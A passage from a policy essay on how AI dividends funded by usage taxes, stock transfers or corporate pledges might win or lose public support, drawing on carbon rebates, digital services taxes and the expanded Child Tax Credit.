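An AI levy could therefore start out popular and lose support as people noticed its effect on prices. But they would find that effect harder to judge than the buyers in the experiment did, because many things change prices at once. If AI was getting cheaper anyway, a tax might only slow the fall, and few customers would notice. During inflation, they might blame the levy for much larger price increases than it had caused, as many Canadians did with the carbon charge.

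The closest real levies are digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the revenue of large online companies. In *Navigating the Amazon*, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees to sellers by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. In an earlier version of the paper (Muddasani and Langenmayr 2025), they had estimated the average fee increase at only about half the tax. The exact pass-through is therefore uncertain, but they conclude in both versions that large digital companies bear only a small part of the burden.

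When the United Kingdom introduced its digital services tax, Google and Amazon raised their charges but eBay did not, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. Google gave the tax as its reason. An AI company could likewise blame a tax for higher prices on every subscriber's bill, much as Ontario made petrol stations display the cost of the carbon charge.

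Companies are less likely to pass the full amount of a profits tax on to customers. In *The Asymmetric Incidence of Business Taxes*, Winter, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2025) asked German executives how their companies would cover a hypothetical tax increase. The table shows where each €100 of the extra tax would come from.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower payouts to owners | €24 |
| Higher prices | €18 |
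| Lower wages or fewer jobs | €17 |
| Less investment | €15 |
| Reserves | €13 |
| Other sources, such as new debt and tax saving | €13 |

When asked about a tax cut instead, the executives said they would use only €2 of every €100 to lower prices. If AI companies behaved similarly, repealing a levy would not undo most of the price increases it had caused, and households would also lose the dividend. The executives were answering questions about hypothetical taxes, and most of their firms were very unlike an AI developer. But Winter and colleagues found that companies' stated plans helped predict what they later did about jobs.

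A transfer of existing shares should affect prices least, because it changes who owns the company but not the cost of serving each customer. Korinek and Lockwood note that a government can tax rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, without discouraging useful activity. But a levy that also applies to future shares makes new capital more expensive, and customers may eventually pay for that.

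Shareholders would bear most of the cost of a transfer. Share ownership in the United States is extremely unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites figures that put its Gini coefficient above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. Most people would therefore lose little or nothing, but opponents could truthfully tell anyone with a pension fund that the levy had reduced its value. AI companies' employees could also oppose the Sanders levy, because it would apply to new shares issued as pay, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

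### The usage tax that economists recommend is easy to see

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax as a percentage added to what customers pay for AI. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt AI that one business buys from another and charge the tax only on final use, which makes it in effect a sales tax. Taxing business use would raise the cost of producing other things and could discourage companies from investing in AI.

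The exemption makes economic sense but creates a political problem. Someone with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would pay $24 a year at a 10 percent rate. If households accounted for a fifth of the $300 billion spent on AI, the tax would raise $6 billion, or about $18 for each American. The subscriber would lose a net $6 a year, and someone who doesn't pay for AI would gain $18. As with a carbon rebate, people who use less than average gain, but here the sums are small and those who lose can see the charge on their bills.

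Taxing business use as well would raise five times as much and hide most of the levy in the prices of other goods. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, lists low-visibility taxes among the ways to keep organised opposition from building up. Low visibility may have helped Switzerland's levy. Governments would have to choose between taxing consumer use alone, which distorts the economy less, and taxing business use too, which voters are less likely to notice.

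Irwin and colleagues expect that companies may pass token taxes on to consumers, but they call for economic modelling because nobody yet knows how much of the cost they would pass on. The tax would also be hard to collect from companies that run open models on their own computers, because they don't buy tokens and so there is no sale to tax.

### An illustration: a gain that looks like a loss

Suppose a one-person household receives an AI dividend of $820 a year, while the usage tax that pays for it adds $600 to the household's costs. In Ontario in 2019, people's average estimate of their carbon rebate was 69 percent of the true amount. Among those who knew they had received a rebate, the average estimate was 91 percent of the true amount. The table applies both figures to the AI dividend, rounded to the nearest $5.

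| | True amounts | Sees 69% of the payment | Sees 91% of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | $820 | $565 | $745 |
| Higher prices | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Net result | +$220 | −$35 | +$145 |

The household gains $220, but if it made Ontario's average error, it would think it had lost about $35. It needs to notice at least 73 percent of the payment to see any gain, so knowing that the payment exists could be enough to change its view. Even then, people might not believe they had gained, as the French experiment showed.

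The illustration assumes that the household sees the whole price increase. Drivers could see roughly what the carbon charge cost them, but an AI tax hidden in insurance premiums and shop prices is much harder to detect. If the household noticed only half of the $600, it would think it had gained $265, even if it saw only 69 percent of the dividend. If opponents convinced it that the tax cost $900, it would think it had lost $335. Support would therefore depend heavily on which side people believed about a cost they could not check themselves.

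With a stock-funded payment of the same size and no price increase, the household would still see a gain of $565 at the 69 percent rate. People who underestimate such a payment are less grateful for it, but they have no reason to think they are losing money. This is probably the most important financial difference between the two designs.

A usage tax could not yet fund an $820 dividend, which would require about $2.8 trillion of spending on AI at a 10 percent rate. If the dividend were the $88 in the first table and costs were proportionally lower, the household would gain about $24 but think it had lost about $4. Neither amount is likely to decide many votes.

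### Reasons to expect a different result

A carbon tax is meant to change how households live, and people who doubted that it would help the climate, as many in France did, saw little reason to put up with it. An AI dividend requires no such change, so its supporters only have to convince people that the money will arrive.

Some supporters want an AI tax to change how companies behave. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called for a tax on AI tokens and robots because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Fortune (2026). Such a tax could win workers' support without requiring anything of them as consumers. But if it kept people in work, companies would use less AI, so the dividend would shrink, as a carbon rebate does when emissions fall.

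The payment could also grow far larger than any a carbon tax could fund. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI can do all the essential mental work in the economy. Because software is easy to copy, the physical equipment it runs on, such as chips and robots, would limit production. The owners of that equipment would receive a growing share of all income, and a dividend tied to their income would grow too. If the companies in the Sanders fund became ten times as valuable, a 4 percent payout would rise from $820 to $8,200 a person.

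A payment that large would be hard to overlook, but it would cost about $2.8 trillion a year, and other parts of the government would want some of the money. Alaska's politicians cut the dividend even though residents valued it highly, and the larger it was, the more they saved by cutting it. A larger payment would probably be harder to abolish, but a government might still take part of it.

The best reason to doubt that the carbon cases apply to AI schemes is that people who had lost their jobs to AI might need the money to live on. Hardly anyone in Canada or Switzerland depended on the carbon rebate, whereas retired Americans depend on Social Security and have defended it fiercely. But people would defend an AI scheme for this reason only if it survived until they needed it. In its early years, most people would still have wages, and the payment would be small.

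Needing a dividend more might not give people more political power to protect it. Irwin and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI revenue with oil states that do not rely on their citizens' work or taxes and can more easily neglect them. For this reason, they argue for passing an AI tax early. People without jobs cannot strike, and they pay little income tax, so voting may be their main way to protect the dividend.

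### Companies can campaign and parties can claim the scheme

Millions of drivers disliked Canada's carbon charge, but a political party had to organise them. AI companies are few and rich, and they already have lobbyists. Saunders points out in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that AI companies' investors have set up political committees with $100 million or more to elect opponents of regulation. The people who would receive a dividend have no comparable organisation. In this respect, an AI levy could be easier to attack than a carbon tax.

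The industry is not united, though. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told Fortune that the company was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its AI use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes. Companies that generally favour sharing AI wealth may still fight a particular bill, especially if it takes half their shares.

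The US government could also act on the companies' behalf against schemes in other countries. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs against countries that kept their digital services taxes. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so a government elsewhere might have to choose between its AI dividend and its exports. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would find it easier to resist this pressure.

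Public stakes in AI companies are not yet identified with one party, since both Trump and Sanders have supported them. Saunders expects the parties to disagree about how to use the money, with the left wanting a fund to pay for services such as health care and child care, and the right preferring a cheque that people can spend as they like. The Sanders plan leaves room for both services and cheques.

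The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, according to Axios, so control could change with elections. If one government sent cheques and the next spent the money on services, voters could come to associate the dividend with one party, much as Canadians associated the carbon rebate with the Liberals.

### Which benefit programmes lasted

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has lasted since 1965. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. But they also note that Medicare did not lead the government to cover other groups, though some of its sponsors had hoped it would; people defended their own benefits without demanding that others receive them.

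Organised defenders also helped other laws. EconoFact gives the example of the 1935 Wagner Act, which strengthened unions by guaranteeing American workers the right to organise. EconoFact adds that programmes can give governments new capacities that make later reforms easier. A token tax might do this, because tax officials would need ways to check how much AI each company sold. But a government could still use those officials to raise revenue after it had stopped paying the dividend.

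The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 shows that a large and visible payment can still disappear quickly. Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and the government began paying it monthly. The Week's *Voters who benefitted from Biden's expanded child tax credit now lean Republican* cites a study that found it kept more than three million children a month out of poverty. Michener's report for the Roosevelt Institute describes how supporters expected parents to defend the credit so strongly that Congress would have to make it permanent. The expansion expired at the end of 2021, after Republicans and one Democratic senator, Joe Manchin, refused to extend it.

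Families felt the loss of the expanded Child Tax Credit, but their unhappiness did not bring the payments back. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that 3.7 million more children were in poverty in January 2022 than the month before. Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026) found that each $1,000 of lost benefits lowered a measure of families' confidence in the economy by about 2.4 percent. The effect lasted through 2024 and included their views of government policy.

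The Week reports that people who had received the credit leaned Republican after the payments stopped, although Democrats had created it and most opposition to extending it came from Republicans. Inflation was rising and many voters were turning against the government, so the lost payments may explain only part of this. Still, this pattern suggests that politicians cannot count on voters to punish whoever ended a benefit.

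Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic member of Congress who had promoted a larger credit for two decades, told the Los Angeles Times that the credit had too little time to become established. "You need permanence at the outset," she said. The expiry date helped opponents, who only had to block the credit's renewal, but Canada's charge and Austria's payment had no expiry date and governments ended both. The Roosevelt Institute's *Why This Matters* reports another of Michener's explanations, that the credit created few defenders partly because of whom it was meant for. A dividend for every resident would have an even less distinct group of recipients.

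The Sanders dividend would have much the same weakness as the credit, because it too would stop if Congress did nothing. If a law paid the money automatically, opponents would have to win a vote to stop it.

Even that vote might not be hard to win. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that AI taxes have an advantage because Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The next majority can repeal the tax the same way.

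Saunders cites a different precedent for benefits that the powerful offer before anyone forces them to. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance to weaken the socialists, and it lasted for a century. Saunders thinks it lasted because the state was strong enough to make industrialists pay. The companies that design an AI pledge would also have to pay for it. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner of AI.

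### Predictions for each design

If a usage tax appears on household bills, Canada's experience should be the best guide. Opponents would campaign on the cost, especially when other prices were rising, and many households that gained overall would think they were losing. A government would probably then abolish the tax and the dividend together. This prediction would be wrong if both survived high inflation and a change of government, despite a major party's campaign against them.

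A tax on AI use that falls mostly on businesses should attract less public anger and last longer. The danger to its dividend would come from the finance ministry, as it did in Austria. In a budget crisis, the government would probably cut the payment and keep the tax. Austria would prove a poor guide if the government instead protected the full payment by raising other taxes or cutting other spending, or if it repealed the tax while still short of money.

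In a stock-funded scheme, the fund should last, but the dividend should shrink as a share of what the fund could pay. The first cut would probably come when the government needed money for services, even if the shares had kept their value. Evidence against this prediction would include a legislature paying the full dividend through a severe deficit, or giving the shares back to the companies. Giving them back would mean that the fund itself was less secure than Alaska's.

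Public opinion will probably matter least for a company's voluntary pledge. The company would give mainly to causes it had chosen, and would give less when its finances worsened or its competitors gave nothing. This prediction would be wrong if a company paid every resident an equal amount and kept paying through several years of losses. A company could also disprove it sooner by giving the public a legal right to the money before large profits arrived.

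All four predictions assume that most people still live mainly on wages. If AI took a large share of jobs and the dividend became many people's main income, they would probably defend it much more strongly than anyone defended a carbon rebate, and governments would probably find it very hard to cut. If a government halved the dividend when a fifth of adults depended on it, and then won the next election, that would show that widespread need was not enough to protect it.
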